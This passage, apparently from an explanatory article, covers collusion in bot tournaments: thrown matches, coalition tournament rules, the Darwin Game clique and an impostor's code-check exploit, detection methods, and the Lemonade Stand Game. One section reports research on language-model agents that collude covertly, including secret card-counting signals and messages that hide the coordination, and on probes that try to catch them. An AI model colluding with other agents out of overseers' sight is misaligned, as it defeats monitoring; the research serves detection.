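| Fox | 2 | Nobody | 142 |
| Rooster | 4 | Foxes | 128–131 |
| Strong outsider | 7 | – | 88–99 |
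| Chicken | 24 | Foxes and Roosters | 72–75 |
| Weak outsider | 6 | – | 54–71 |

A program often had several equally good moves, and the partners recognised each other by which one they chose. Once a helper recognised a program it was supposed to lose to, it passed every turn until the game ended.

A program that drew every match would have scored 84 points. Each Fox won 58 matches, 56 of them against its own helpers. If the partners had drawn with each other instead, all 30 would have finished on 84 to 87 points, behind the seven strong outsiders, and none would have reached the knockout.

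The group entered more programs than it needed. Each Chicken added two points to a Fox's total, and the best outsider finished 15 points above the all-draw score, so eight Chickens and five Foxes, 13 programs in all, would have been enough to put every Fox above every outsider. However, the group couldn't know beforehand how many weak programs other people would enter, and strong outsiders would gain points by beating them, so a large margin made sense.

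### Why one winner wasn't enough

Suppose Ann enters one program and Ben enters four. Every honest match is a draw, and Ann's program is the fastest, so it wins every tie-break. A win earns two points and a draw earns one.

| Format | Ben's programs play honestly | One beneficiary, three helpers | Two beneficiaries, two helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | Ann wins on the tie-break | Ben wins, 7 points to 4 | Ben wins, 6 points to 4 |
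| Knockout | Ann wins | Ann wins | Ann wins |
| League, then a final between the top two | Ann wins | Ann wins the final | Ben's two programs meet in the final |

In the league, the helpers' losses add to the beneficiary's total. In the knockout, Ben's programs can let each other win, but whichever one meets Ann's program still loses. Ben also loses in the combined format if he promotes only one program, because Ann's program finishes second in the league and wins the final. He has to fill both places in the final to keep her out.

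The Cambridge group did this on a larger scale, with six beneficiaries for five knockout places. It also optimised the two Foxes for speed in case an outsider got through.

Players can benefit from collusion in a knockout when results run in a circle. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) calculates how much two players can raise the chance that one of them wins the tournament by fixing their match. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three players' chances of winning the tournament add up to 1, so at least one pair has a combined chance of no more than 2/3. If that pair reverses the result of its match, one of the two becomes unbeaten. A knockout, like any other rule that always crowns an unbeaten player, must then choose that player, so the pair's combined chance rises to 1, a gain of at least 1/3.

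In a knockout with a random bracket, a pair can never gain more than this. Choosing the player with the most wins is the worst possible rule by the same measure, because a pair's gain can approach 1. If many players are tied on wins, almost any two of them can fix their match and put one of them ahead of everyone else.

Larger coalitions can gain more by colluding. Schneider and colleagues show that under any rule that always crowns an unbeaten player, a coalition of $k$ players can, in some tournaments, raise its combined chance of winning by at least $(k-1)/(2k-1)$. For a coalition of 30, this is about 0.49. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) presents a rule that limits the gain for groups of three to 1/2, compared with a theoretical minimum of 2/5.

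These limits do little against helpers like the Chickens, which have almost no chance of winning and so give up almost nothing by losing. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a rule that handles them better. If one player throws a match to another, the partner's chance of winning the tournament rises by at most three times as much as the thrower's falls, so a program with almost no chance of winning can give a partner little help. The guarantee covers only pairs, though, and many programmers would dislike that the rule picks the winner partly by chance unless somebody is unbeaten.

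### Limiting entries and hiding names

A limit on entries per author stops one person from entering a large number of programs, but it also prevents an honest programmer from trying several ideas. The Cambridge limit of ten would have kept a single programmer below the 13 programs calculated above, but three colleagues could have entered 30 between them. With a limit of one each, they would have needed ten more accomplices to reach 13, or fictitious entrants like the Romanian student Slany and Kienreich invented.

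The Cambridge rules also banned entrants from using each other's code. The three colleagues therefore wrote their programs separately and in different languages, so a search for copied code would not have connected them.

Billings made opponents anonymous in 1999, which stops a helper from identifying its partner by name. Anonymity does little harm to honest programs, since they can still adapt to the moves they see. But a Cambridge program was able to recognise its opponent from its moves alone. An organiser can block some other signals, for example by delivering every move after the same fixed delay to hide thinking time, but has no similar way to hide the moves themselves.

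### Drawing the pairings at random

In a full round-robin, random pairing changes only the order of the matches. Random pairing is more useful in a knockout, where a coalition that knows the bracket can work out in advance which match to throw. Schneider and colleagues recommend publishing the bracket as late as possible, because in their model a colluding pair can gain up to three times as much when it knows the bracket. Late publication can inconvenience athletes and spectators, but not bots.

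Random pairing also makes it harder for an organiser to favour a particular entrant. *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy* (2025) lists bracket fixing, bribery and deliberate losses by a coalition as the most widely studied ways to manipulate a knockout tournament.

Helpers that recognise their partner during the match don't need the bracket in advance. If eight of the 16 programs in a knockout are helpers for one of the others, that program has an 8 in 15 chance of a first-round opponent that will lose to it on purpose.

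### Voiding matches between partners

If the Cambridge organisers had scored every match within the group as a draw, the collusion would have achieved nothing, but they would have had to know that all three authors were working together. A rule that covered only programs by the same author would have failed, because each Fox would still have beaten at least 19 of the other two authors' 20 programs twice, for a total of at least 122 points. Such a rule also takes ordinary wins away from honest people with several entries.

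Murdoch and Zieliński tested a method that doesn't require the organiser to know who the partners are. They modelled it on an election system. Much like Billings's elimination division, it removes the lowest scorers in stages, along with every point others earned against them. When they applied it to the Cambridge table, it eliminated all the Chickens, but also the weak outsiders. The two Foxes and the seven strong outsiders remained, with no good way to separate them because they drew with each other.

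In rock-paper-scissors, this method would hurt honest players more, because it discards the points that strong programs earn from weak ones. Helpers can also influence the order in which programs drop out.

### Counting matches won

Scoring by matches won made feeding much less effective in the earlier 50-bot example, because the beneficiary would have beaten about half of its helpers anyway. The Cambridge league also scored by matches won, but this did little to protect it. The Foxes would otherwise have drawn with their helpers, and even the best outsider won only 16 of its 84 matches, so thrown matches gave the Foxes a large advantage.

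Counting individual games would probably have been worse, since a helper could throw all six games in a match. Scoring by matches won is therefore a reasonable defence where most honest matches have a winner, but it gives a program no extra credit for exploiting a weak opponent thoroughly.

### Detecting collusion from match records

To expose the Cambridge group, an organiser would have had to read the code of a Rooster or a Chicken, because the winning Fox contained no recognition code. Murdoch and Zieliński left it out of the Foxes because the helpers did all the recognising, and this also made the Foxes faster. The Roosters finished third to sixth, so someone who checked all five programs in the knockout could have found the recognition code.

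Murdoch and Zieliński suggested that an expert could look for players that were unusually unlucky or whose skill seemed to change suddenly. A program that passes until it loses would have been easy to spot, but a coalition that expects such checks can lose more convincingly. In *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, Yan (2010) took a similar view of human players who secretly share card information by telephone. He thought this was very hard, if not impossible, to prevent, and challenged AI researchers to match human experts at finding collusion in game records.

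Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, built an early detector that needed no description of what collusion looks like. They tested it on a shortened form of three-player Texas hold'em poker. Their program estimates how much each player can expect to win at every point in a hand. The effect of player $k$ on player $j$ is the total change in $j$'s estimate across $k$'s decisions:

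$$C(j,k)=\sum_{\text{decisions by }k}\left(V_j^{\text{after}}-V_j^{\text{before}}\right).$$

In one of their examples, A and B might be colluding against C.

| Effect on | A's decisions | B's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | −3 | +13 |
| **B** | +8 | −6 |
| **C** | −5 | −7 |

The researchers calculated two scores from such tables. Total impact is the sum of the effects that the pair's decisions had on the pair itself, here −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. Marginal impact compares how each player treated its partner with how it treated everyone else. A's decisions helped B by 8 and hurt C by 5, a difference of 13. The difference for B is 20, so the pair's marginal impact is 13 + 20 = 33.

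The researchers had no records of human games with known colluders, so they created 14 poker programs, a strong and a weak version of each of seven types. Two of these types formed the colluding pairs, in which each partner weighted the other's winnings at 90% of its own. Two other types were "accidental colluders", which always favoured whoever sat to their left or right. Every possible trio played a million hands.

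The researchers ranked all 91 pairs four times, once for each combination of the two scores and two ways of estimating expected winnings. Both colluding pairs came in the top four every time. The weak pair lost money overall, so looking only at winnings would have missed it. With 100,000 hands per trio, the strong pair came first in both rankings and the weak pair came third or fourth.

The accidental colluders ranked above at least one genuine pair in three of the four original rankings. The method is therefore good for choosing whom to investigate, but it can't establish that two players had an agreement. The 43 programs also form 903 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest pairs would accuse about nine pairs even if no one colluded.

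The organiser of a two-player rock-paper-scissors tournament could do something similar by comparing a bot's result against one opponent with its results against others of the same strength. This would expose a helper that loses all 1,000 rounds to its partner. It would also flag FlatBot3 for its heavy losses to AntiFlatBot, though the two aren't colluding. A helper that plays randomly against a rival would probably escape detection, because honest bots often switch to random play when they are losing.

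Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information Theoretic Approach to Detect Collusion in Multi-Agent Games*, tested a different measure, mutual information, on repeated rock-paper-scissors and poker. Mutual information is how much knowing one player's move reduces uncertainty about another's, and it is zero if the players choose independently. In the three-player version of rock-paper-scissors described earlier, partners with a shared secret always play different moves. Each partner's moves look perfectly random, with an uncertainty of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. But seeing one partner's move leaves only two possibilities for the other, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.58 bits per round. Honest adaptive bots can also produce a positive value, because they respond to each other's earlier moves.

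Other detectors look for unusual pairs. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, 2022) applied a standard outlier-detection method to two real datasets, each with more than 170,000 players and 100,000 matches. Outlier detection works best when collusion is rare. In the simulations in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), performance held up against several rings of colluding reviewers and fell only with ten rings of 150 members each, when collusion was common enough to change what looked normal.

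The Cambridge league had a similar problem. The helpers threw 304 matches, more than all the honest wins in the league combined. A detector that assumed a typical win was honest would have learned to treat thrown matches as honest.

### Looking inside the players

Some of the newest detectors examine the internal state of language models as well as their actions. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on committee discussions in which they had told some agents to collude. They tested the probes on blackjack games in which partners secretly signalled to each other while counting cards. The best method for each of four models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random colluding case above a random honest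 one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The probes transferred only partly to agents that had begun colluding without instructions. Collusion was also hard to detect by reading the agents' messages, which mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes in one set of such games.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a detector that needs no labelled examples and looks for what two agents' internal states share. In 99% of the committee runs that it correctly flagged, the pair it ranked highest was either the colluders or the other two agents, compared with 33% by chance. This test could not be repeated on a set of unfamiliar tasks because the detector flagged too few runs.

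*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) gives a good reason to distrust the near-perfect scores. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The probe method of Rose and colleagues could not tell these agents from the colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained on both groups scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the agents' input.

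The researchers then let agents choose whether to collude and trained a probe on those choices. It scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. When set to flag 1% of episodes without collusion, it caught 45% of attempts.

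## The Darwin Game: a coalition among rival authors

In 2020, ten rival programmers agreed to enter bots with largely identical code. Southampton could let its helpers finish last because one group owned all the programs, but each of these ten wanted to win. Their agreement therefore had to give every member a chance of coming first and stop members from cheating each other, but one member cheated anyway and won.

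### Sharing five points

The game comes from a college class that Zvi Mowshowitz took in 2001 and described online in 2017. The pseudonymous organiser lsusr ran a new version on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, and set out its rules in *The Darwin Game* (2020). In each round, two bots choose whole numbers from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each bot scores its own number; otherwise both score zero. Two bots that alternate 2 and 3 share all the available points and score 250 each over 100 rounds.

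Each author starts with 100 copies of a bot in a common pool. The organiser pairs the copies at random, every pair plays a match, and each author's share of the total points becomes their share of the next pool. lsusr called each cycle a "round", but "generation" avoids confusion with the single choices inside a match.

In lsusr's version, bots knew the generation number and could read their opponent's source code. Two copies of the same bot automatically scored 250 each. lsusr encouraged authors to make agreements with each other but forbade them from coordinating multiple entries of their own. Only people whose LessWrong accounts predated the announcement could make agreements, which made it harder to invent a partner like Constantin Ionescu.

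The bots didn't learn anything from one generation to the next because they couldn't save information between matches and their code never changed. Selection altered only the number of copies of each bot. Some bots adapted to an opponent during a match, but people had decided beforehand which bots would side with each other.

### When a clique outgrows the rest

Suppose clique members share the points with each other and always play 3 against outsiders. An outsider can also play 3, or it can give way and play 2. The table gives the row player's score over 100 rounds.

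| | Against a clique member | Against a folding outsider | Against a refusing outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clique member** | 250 | 300 | 0 |
| **Folding outsider** | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| **Refusing outsider** | 0 | 250 | 250 |

If every outsider refuses, the larger side wins quickly. A clique with 60% of the pool averages 150 points per match and the outsiders average 100, so the clique's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. A clique that starts with 40% dies out at the same speed.

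Outsiders who fold help the clique. If $c$, $f$ and $r$ are the shares of clique members, folders and refusers, the clique outgrows the refusers when $c+0.6f>0.5$ and outgrows the folders when $r<1/6$.

The clique can fail both tests at first and still win, because folders outscore refusers and gradually fill the pool, giving the clique more bots to exploit. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *The Darwin Pregame* (2017) calculated that a clique with 28% of the pool would win if 31% were folders and 41% refusers, but would die out if 30% were folders and 42% refusers.

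As a compromise, Mowshowitz had his own bot alternate 2 and 3 even against an opponent that always played 3. Over 100 rounds, his bot would score 100 and the opponent 150. His bot would get zero by refusing, and the opponent would still earn less than it would by sharing.

Mowshowitz's classmate David organised a clique in which every member would open with 2, 0, 2, cooperate with anyone who did the same, and play 3 against everyone else. The signal earned two partners 4 points each instead of the 7.5 each they could have had. David and two others broke the agreement by also cooperating with outsiders. As Mowshowitz remembers it, after one generation these three had grown from 100 copies each to about 130, his own bot had 109, and the loyal members had 98 each. The loyal members then died out. Mowshowitz thought that about two more loyal members might have been enough for the clique to take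 over.

### Code that checks its partner

The LessWrong user Vanilla_cabs thought the 2001 clique had failed because it couldn't enforce its agreement, and proposed a shared program called CloneBot.

1. CloneBot reads its opponent's source code and compares the shared part, line by line, with its own. If they differ, it treats the opponent as an outsider.
2. Below the shared part, each author can add a private section, or payload, which runs only from generation 90. CloneBot ignores what the payload does, but checks that every line is indented far enough to keep it from changing the shared code.
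3. If the opponent passes, the two bots alternate 2 and 3 from the first round. They use the payloads and the generation number to decide which of them starts with 3.

This avoids any loss from signalling. Two bots that don't recognise each other and choose 2 or 3 at random until their moves differ lose an average of 1.5 points each before they start alternating. That is only 0.6% of 250 points, but a bot that scored 250 in every match would grow by about 80% over 100 generations relative to one that scored 248.5.

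The agreement also needed enough members to be worth joining. Vanilla_cabs promised to call it off if five or fewer people pledged, and kept the names private until shortly before the deadline so that a short list wouldn't discourage anyone from joining. Of the ten people on the final list, eight submitted working clones, one submitted nothing, and one, Multicore, submitted an impostor.

Another entrant, Measure, refused to join and called the plan "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium". If the clique eliminated all the outsiders, its members would be competing with each other again. Everyone might prefer that no clique existed, but once one did, each person would do better inside it. Vanilla_cabs replied that the rules allowed coordination and that other people might be forming cliques in secret.

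Measure also asked potential members how surprised they would be if someone got past the code check or if someone who had pledged didn't submit a clone, and both happened.

### Members who planned to cheat

Vanilla_cabs had deliberately left a hole in an early version of CloneBot to find out who could be trusted to look for subtler ones. The hole let an author redefine parts of the shared program from inside the payload. Of the three members who saw the code early, only Lanrian reported the problem. Taleuntum and philh both noticed it and planned to use it. When Vanilla_cabs asked philh whether the code was secure, philh answered, "I don't see anything I want to flag."

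After Vanilla_cabs closed the loophole, philh and Taleuntum found no other way to cheat and submitted genuine clones. The check therefore kept at least two people to an agreement they had wanted to break.

Multicore spent more than eight hours looking for another way in, and found one that used an obscure text character called a group separator. CloneBot's checking function treated this character as the end of a line, but Python, the language that ran the bots, did not. Multicore replaced the line breaks after a comment with group separators. The shared code still passed the clones' check, but Python treated everything from the comment to the payload as one long comment, ignored it, and ran Multicore's own code from the start.

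Multicore's entry, EarlyBirdMimicBot, shared points with the clones as agreed but also cooperated with outsiders, as David's bot had in 2001. The clones recognized each other by reading source code, which was harder to copy than a signal made of moves. This still wasn't secure, because they checked the text of the code and not how Python would interpret it.

Multicore also had two helper bots, submitted by people who had no time to write their own entries. The helpers played 3 twice, then played 2 for the rest of the match if their opponent had opened with 2, 2. EarlyBirdMimicBot could discover this by simulating them, and would then win by 298 points to 202. The helpers were probably not decisive. Taleuntum simulated a small version of the tournament before the official results and found that the helpers gave an early lead that later disappeared.

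### Three runs of the contest

lsusr ran the 54-bot contest three times, because the first run had two programming errors and the second left out one entry by mistake.

| Run | What happened to the clones | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| First, the "Mutant Game" | Outlasted all the ordinary outsiders | CliqueZviBot, Taleuntum's clone |
| Second | All eight died in generations 42 to 60 | EarlyBirdMimicBot, with three outsiders still alive |
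| Official | Died out before generation 90 | EarlyBirdMimicBot, with no other survivors |

In the official run, Measure's bot led for the first 20 generations even though it didn't belong to the clique. It was good at exploiting the simple bots that lsusr had added to the field, much as Billings had added dummy bots. It also hijacked AbstractSpyTreeBot, an entry that simulated its opponents, and made it play 0 every round. EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead between generations 21 and 40 and kept it, according to lsusr's *The Darwin Game—Conclusion* (2020).

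At first the clones tried to share points with outsiders, but they became steadily more aggressive between generations 10 and 60. Vanilla_cabs originally wanted the clones' hostility to depend on the clique's share of the pool. The rules stopped bots from looking up the population, so the clones followed a fixed schedule and became hostile regardless of their numbers.

In a comment on lsusr's *The Darwin Game—Rounds 10 to 20* (2020), Multicore observed that the clones were losing ground by generation 20 of the second run and predicted that, without critical mass, their hostility would hurt them more than their opponents. *The Darwin Game—Rounds 21-500* (2020) lists the deaths of all eight clones over the next 40 generations. Silly 2 Bot, which gave in to every opponent by always playing 2, survived until generation 43 and outlasted one of them.

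The fighting between the clones and the outsiders helped the impostor. In a hypothetical pool of 30% fully hostile clones, 60% outsiders that refuse to fold and 10% mimics that cooperate with both, the clones average 100 points per match, the outsiders 175 and the mimics 250. After one generation, the mimics' share of the pool rises to 16% and the clones' falls to 19%. The mimics grow because the other two groups waste their matches against each other, although no mimic takes more than half the points in any match.

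Multicore's betrayal therefore probably decided who won, but it doesn't explain why the clones lost. If Multicore had submitted an honest clone, the clique would have started with nine of the 54 bots, or 17% of the pool instead of 15%. Under the payoffs given earlier, a fully hostile clique of that size would outgrow the refusers only if at least two-thirds of the outsiders folded. The clique needed more members or a longer peaceful period to grow.

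lsusr's scoring of matches between copies then made a large lead hard to overturn. When all the remaining bots cooperate, the most common one meets its own copies most often and automatically gets 250 points each time. If matches between different bots average 248.5, a bot with 60% of the pool averages 249.4 and a rival with 40% averages 249.1, and the gap keeps growing. Mowshowitz, whose simple entry came third, therefore thought the contest was mostly about entering the endgame with the largest share.

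In *The 2021 Less Wrong Darwin Game* (2021), authors designed species that foraged for plants and ate each other. That game was too different from the previous year's to show whether a larger clique would have won.

### When only members remain

An agreement with a known end date normally tempts each member to break it just before the others do. CloneBot prevented this by keeping each author's own code, the payload, switched off until generation 90. The members expected a fierce contest once the payloads took over. One hoped that few of the others had chosen to play 3 every round, since bots that did so would score nothing against each other and die out.

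Two members also agreed that, after generation 90, A Very Social Bot and a_comatose_squirrel would recognise each other by lines from the film *The Matrix* in their source code and keep sharing points. In generation 150, a_comatose_squirrel would play 0 every round while its partner played 5, giving the partner 500 points per match. None of the clones' payloads ran, because the clones died too early in the second and official runs, and in the Mutant Game the bots could not detect any generation after 0.

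In *The Mutant Game—Rounds 11 to 30* (2020), lsusr describes two errors in the game engine. The engine always gave the generation number as 0, so the clones never became more hostile and their truce never ended. It also gave each bot its own previous move instead of its opponent's, which broke most strategies for cooperating with strangers. The clones could still share all 5 points per round because they identified each other and chose their opening moves without looking at earlier moves.

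By generation 30, the eight clones made up 81% of the pool and EarlyBirdMimicBot 19%, while all the ordinary outsiders together had less than 1%. The last outsider died out in generation 46 (*The Mutant Game—Rounds 31 to 90*, 2020). This is the clearest demonstration of how much bots gain from reliably recognizing each other when strangers can't cooperate, though it happened only because the game was broken.

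The clones did not share points equally. Normally they would have alternated 2 and 3, but with the wrong previous moves, one bot kept playing 3 and the other kept playing 2. Every match between two different clones therefore ended 300–200, and because the generation number never changed, the same clone always won.

Vanilla_cabs had proposed that the shorter payload win in generation 0 if the two lengths differed by an even number, and the longer one if they differed by an odd number. Payloads of 100, 101 and 102 characters would then form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which 100 beats 102, 102 beats 101, and 101 beats 100.

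Suppose three such clones, A, B and C, have 50%, 30% and 20% of the pool. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They average 255, 235 and 260 points. C grows fastest because the bot it beats is the most common, but as C spreads, B scores more. The three growth factors, here 1.02, 0.94 and 1.04, always add up to 3, so their product is less than 1 unless they are all equal. The product of the three shares therefore keeps shrinking, and the swings widen until one clone dies out. Whichever of the other two beats the other then takes over the whole pool.

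Something like this happened in the Mutant Game, with more clones and more complicated matchups. CliqueZviBot began to shrink around generation 23, and a commenter suggested that the clones it beat were becoming rarer while those that beat it were becoming more common. It recovered as its rivals died, and was the only bot left after generation 245. EarlyBirdMimicBot, the most common bot at generation 30, could no longer gain by cooperating with both sides once the outsiders were gone, and it died in generation 243.

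## Agents that learned to recognise partners or side against a third player

Programmers in the Darwin Game decided before the contest which bots would side with each other. In the Lemonade Stand Game, a three-player game with tournaments from 2009, bots from rival teams had to find a partner during the match, using only the moves they saw. Researchers have also trained agents that developed a recognition signal nobody had programmed, and others that formed alliances once they could sign contracts.

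### Two lemonade stands against a third

Three players each put a lemonade stand at one of twelve places around a circular beach, numbered like the hours on a clock. They choose at the same time, and customers go to the nearest stand. A player scores the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next stand anticlockwise. If two players share a place, they score 6 each and the third scores 12. If all three share a place, they score 8 each. The three scores in a round always total 24, and a match lasts 100 rounds.

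Suppose that Alice sits at 12 o'clock and Bob sits opposite her at 6 o'clock.

| Candy's place | Alice | Bob | Candy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 o'clock | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 o'clock | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 o'clock | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 o'clock | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 o'clock | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Candy scores 6 wherever she sits, because every step away from Alice is a step towards Bob. The partners share the remaining 18 points, so they average 9 each if Candy favours neither.

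Candy can't be held below 6 on average if she chooses her place at random. When the other two are $d$ places apart, with $d$ between 1 and 11, a random player's expected score is

$$6+\frac{(d-6)^2}{6},$$

which is lowest when they sit exactly opposite each other. A lone player facing two partners can therefore guarantee itself 6 and no more, 2 points less than an equal share. In three-player rock-paper-scissors, the partners needed a hidden source of randomness to hold the target to −1/6. Here they need no secret at all, because Candy gains nothing from knowing where they will sit.

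*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) contrasts this arrangement with a "sandwich". If Candy stays at 2 o'clock, Alice can sit at 1 and Bob at 3, so that Candy scores 2 points and they score 11 each. But if Candy moves to 8 o'clock, she scores 10 and they score 7 each, so a sandwich works only against a player that stays put.

Nine teams entered each of the first two tournaments, in December 2009 and November 2010. The organisers counted how often each kind of cooperation occurred.

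| Share of rounds | Three random players | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players sit opposite each other | 22.9% | 67.6% | 96.7% |
| Someone scores less than 6 | 41.7% | 14.8% | 1.6% |

By 2010, two of the three bots sat opposite each other in nearly every round, even though different teams had written them. The 2009 figures exclude one entry that was too slow to rerun.

### Finding a partner from moves alone

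A program called EA2 won the first tournament. Its programmers included Nick Jennings, who had worked on Southampton's team of prisoner's dilemma programs in 2004. This time each group of programmers could enter only one bot, so EA2 had no helpers and had to find a partner among its rivals.

Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues, in *EA2*, describe two ideal partners. "Stick" never moves, so EA2 can sit opposite it. "Follow" sits opposite the place where another player sat in the last round, so EA2 can stay still and wait for it. Real opponents are rarely so simple, and EA2 measures how close each one comes to these two types. Its stick index for player $i$ in round $t$ is

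$$s_i=-\sum_{k=2}^{t-1}\frac{\gamma^{\,t-1-k}}{\Gamma}\,d\big(a_i(k),a_i(k-1)\big)^{\rho},$$

where $a_i(k)$ is the player's place in round $k$, $d$ is the distance between two places, and $\Gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The tournament version used $\gamma=0.75$, which gives recent moves more weight, and $\rho=0.5$.

A player that never moves has an index of 0. A player that has changed place only once in four rounds, by four places, has an index of −0.49 if it moved at the first opportunity and −0.86 if it moved in the latest round. The follow index works the same way, but measures how far a player is from the place opposite another player's last position.

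EA2 then chooses whether to stick or follow. The table gives the average score of each simple strategy against different pairs of opponents.

| Opponents | Stick | Follow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick and Random | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Follow and Random | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Two Sticks | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Two Follows | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Stick and Follow | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |

Sticking against two Follows earns 12 because both move to the place opposite the player that sticks. EA2 picks the best strategy in each row once it has classified its opponents. It also stays in one place for the first five rounds, so that it doesn't look random to a potential partner.

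EA2 averaged 8.62 points per round. Two bots tied for second place, Pujara from Yahoo with 8.52 and RL3 from Rutgers with 8.51. Pujara stayed in one place until its score fell too low. A bot that played uniformly at random came last with 6.99. Random play leaves a bot without a partner, so the other two can sit opposite each other. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament, random play finishes in the middle.

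None of the leading bots had to recognise a particular partner. Each bot paired with whichever player it could predict, and the remaining player became the target. In the three-way matches that Sykulski and colleagues ran afterwards, RL3 paired with EA2 against ACT-R, a bot from Carnegie Mellon. When Pujara took ACT-R's place, RL3 paired with Pujara against EA2.

TeamUP, a later program from the same group, learned more of its behaviour during the match. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) describes how it labels each player as leading, following or neither. It learns by trial and error how these labels change after it leads or follows, and plans its moves accordingly. Extra rewards steer its early exploration towards situations in which another player follows it. Its programmers chose the labels and gave it the aim of finding an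 ally, but it learned for itself how its opponents responded. TeamUP beat EA2 when the researchers tested it against the entries from the first tournament.

Speed mattered as well as accuracy. Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2011), in *Using Iterated Reasoning to Predict Opponent Strategies*, found that many matches were settled within the first several rounds, so simple rules did better than elaborate learning methods. They worked out the best reply to two opponents that either stay put or move at random. If the first stays put with probability $X$ and the second with probability $Y$, the best reply lies between the two places opposite them. The weight on the place opposite the first player is

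$$\frac{X(1-Y)}{X(1-Y)+Y(1-X)}.$$

If the first player stays put 90% of the time and the second 50%, the weight is 0.9, so the bot sits almost directly opposite the first.

The researchers added a bot based on this rule to both fields, along with a more patient one that stayed in place and waited for others to move.

| Added bot | Average score, 2009 field | Average score, 2010 field |
|---|---|---|
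| Quickly sits opposite the steadier player | 8.72 (1st of 10) | 7.80 (10th of 11) |
| Waits for others to move | 8.10 (5th of 10) | 8.30 (1st of 11) |

The reversal probably happened because more of the 2010 entries were looking for a steady bot to sit opposite, so steady bots scored better. TeamUP averaged 8.25 in the 2010 field, more than any other submitted entry.

The 2011 organisers spread the customers unevenly around the beach, so the payoffs changed from game to game. According to *A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning* (Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues, 2012), the Rutgers entry won with a score of 50.4, ahead of Harvard's 49.0. Bots still lost their memory after each 100-round match, as in Billings's competition.

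The draft rules for 2012, on the web page *The Lemonade Stand Game*, would have reset bots only about every 180,000 rounds, giving them much more time to learn how particular opponents behaved. The rules explicitly allowed two bots to collude if the bots worked out how for themselves, but barred teams from discussing the game with each other.

### How the third player can break up a pair

While Alice and Bob sit opposite each other, Candy can't score more than 6, but her choice of place decides how they share the other 18 points. She can therefore punish one of them without lowering her own score.

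Suppose that Candy joins Alice at 12 o'clock, which cuts Alice's score to 6, and then moves to 3 o'clock. Alice now scores 9 at 12 o'clock and would score the same at 9 o'clock, opposite Candy. If Alice moves there to avoid further punishment, Candy's score rises to 9 and Bob is left with 6.

EA2 used a version of this tactic, which its programmers called "carrot and stick". It appears to have helped against RL3 and ACT-R, where EA2 averaged 8.64 and usually ended up as RL3's partner. It failed against RL3 and Pujara, where EA2 averaged 6.84. RL3 had moved opposite Pujara before EA2 found a partner, and punishing RL3 didn't separate them. The tactic works only if the punished bot changes its behaviour when its score falls, so a lone player has no reliable way to regain its equal share of 8.

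Players can also aim at the same target without recognising allies or keeping promises. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) analyses duels with more than two players. In one example, three players hit their targets 5%, 10% and 15% of the time, while the fourth hits 70% of the time. The three weak players all do best by shooting at the strong one. The strong player still has the highest expected payoff, between 0.49 and 0.67 out of a total of 1 in the four cases listed.

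### Recognition signals that evolved

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an evolutionary algorithm produced handshakes that no programmer had written. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), Knight, Harper and colleagues trained three programs, TF1, TF2 and TF3, to take over a small population. Each was a finite state machine, a program with a fixed set of internal states. The current state determines its move, and the players' moves determine its next state.

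The population changed by a procedure called the Moran process.

1. Every member plays a match against every other member.
2. The procedure picks one member to copy, with a probability proportional to its total score.
3. The copy replaces a member picked at random.
4. These steps repeat until only one strategy remains.

During training, a candidate program made up half the starting population, and one of 150 other strategies made up the other half. Training aimed to maximise the candidate's average probability of taking over the population. A program could therefore succeed by helping its own copies, even if it scored badly against the other strategies.

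The researchers identified the handshakes by tracing the machines' states and measuring how often each program cooperated in each round. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects. After that, it cooperates only if its opponent opened the same way, and retaliates if that opponent later defects. When TF2 plays a copy of itself, it cooperates once, defects twice, and then cooperates for the rest of the match. Under the 2004 tournament's payoffs, each copy of TF1 would lose only 2 points by signalling, since both score 1 instead of 3 in the third round. TF3 has no handshake and cooperates with any opponent that cooperates.

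The researchers then compared 164 strategies in populations of up to 14. They measured how often 13 copies of a strategy survived one invader, and how well a single copy could invade a population of another strategy. The Collective Strategy in the table is an existing program with a hand-coded handshake.

| Strategy | Handshake | Survives an invader | Rank as an invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | Programmed | 99.84% | 23 |
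| TF1 | Evolved | 99.73% | 46 |
| TF2 | Evolved | 99.49% | 30 |
| TF3 | None | 95.89% | 16 |
| Chance level | – | 92.86% | – |

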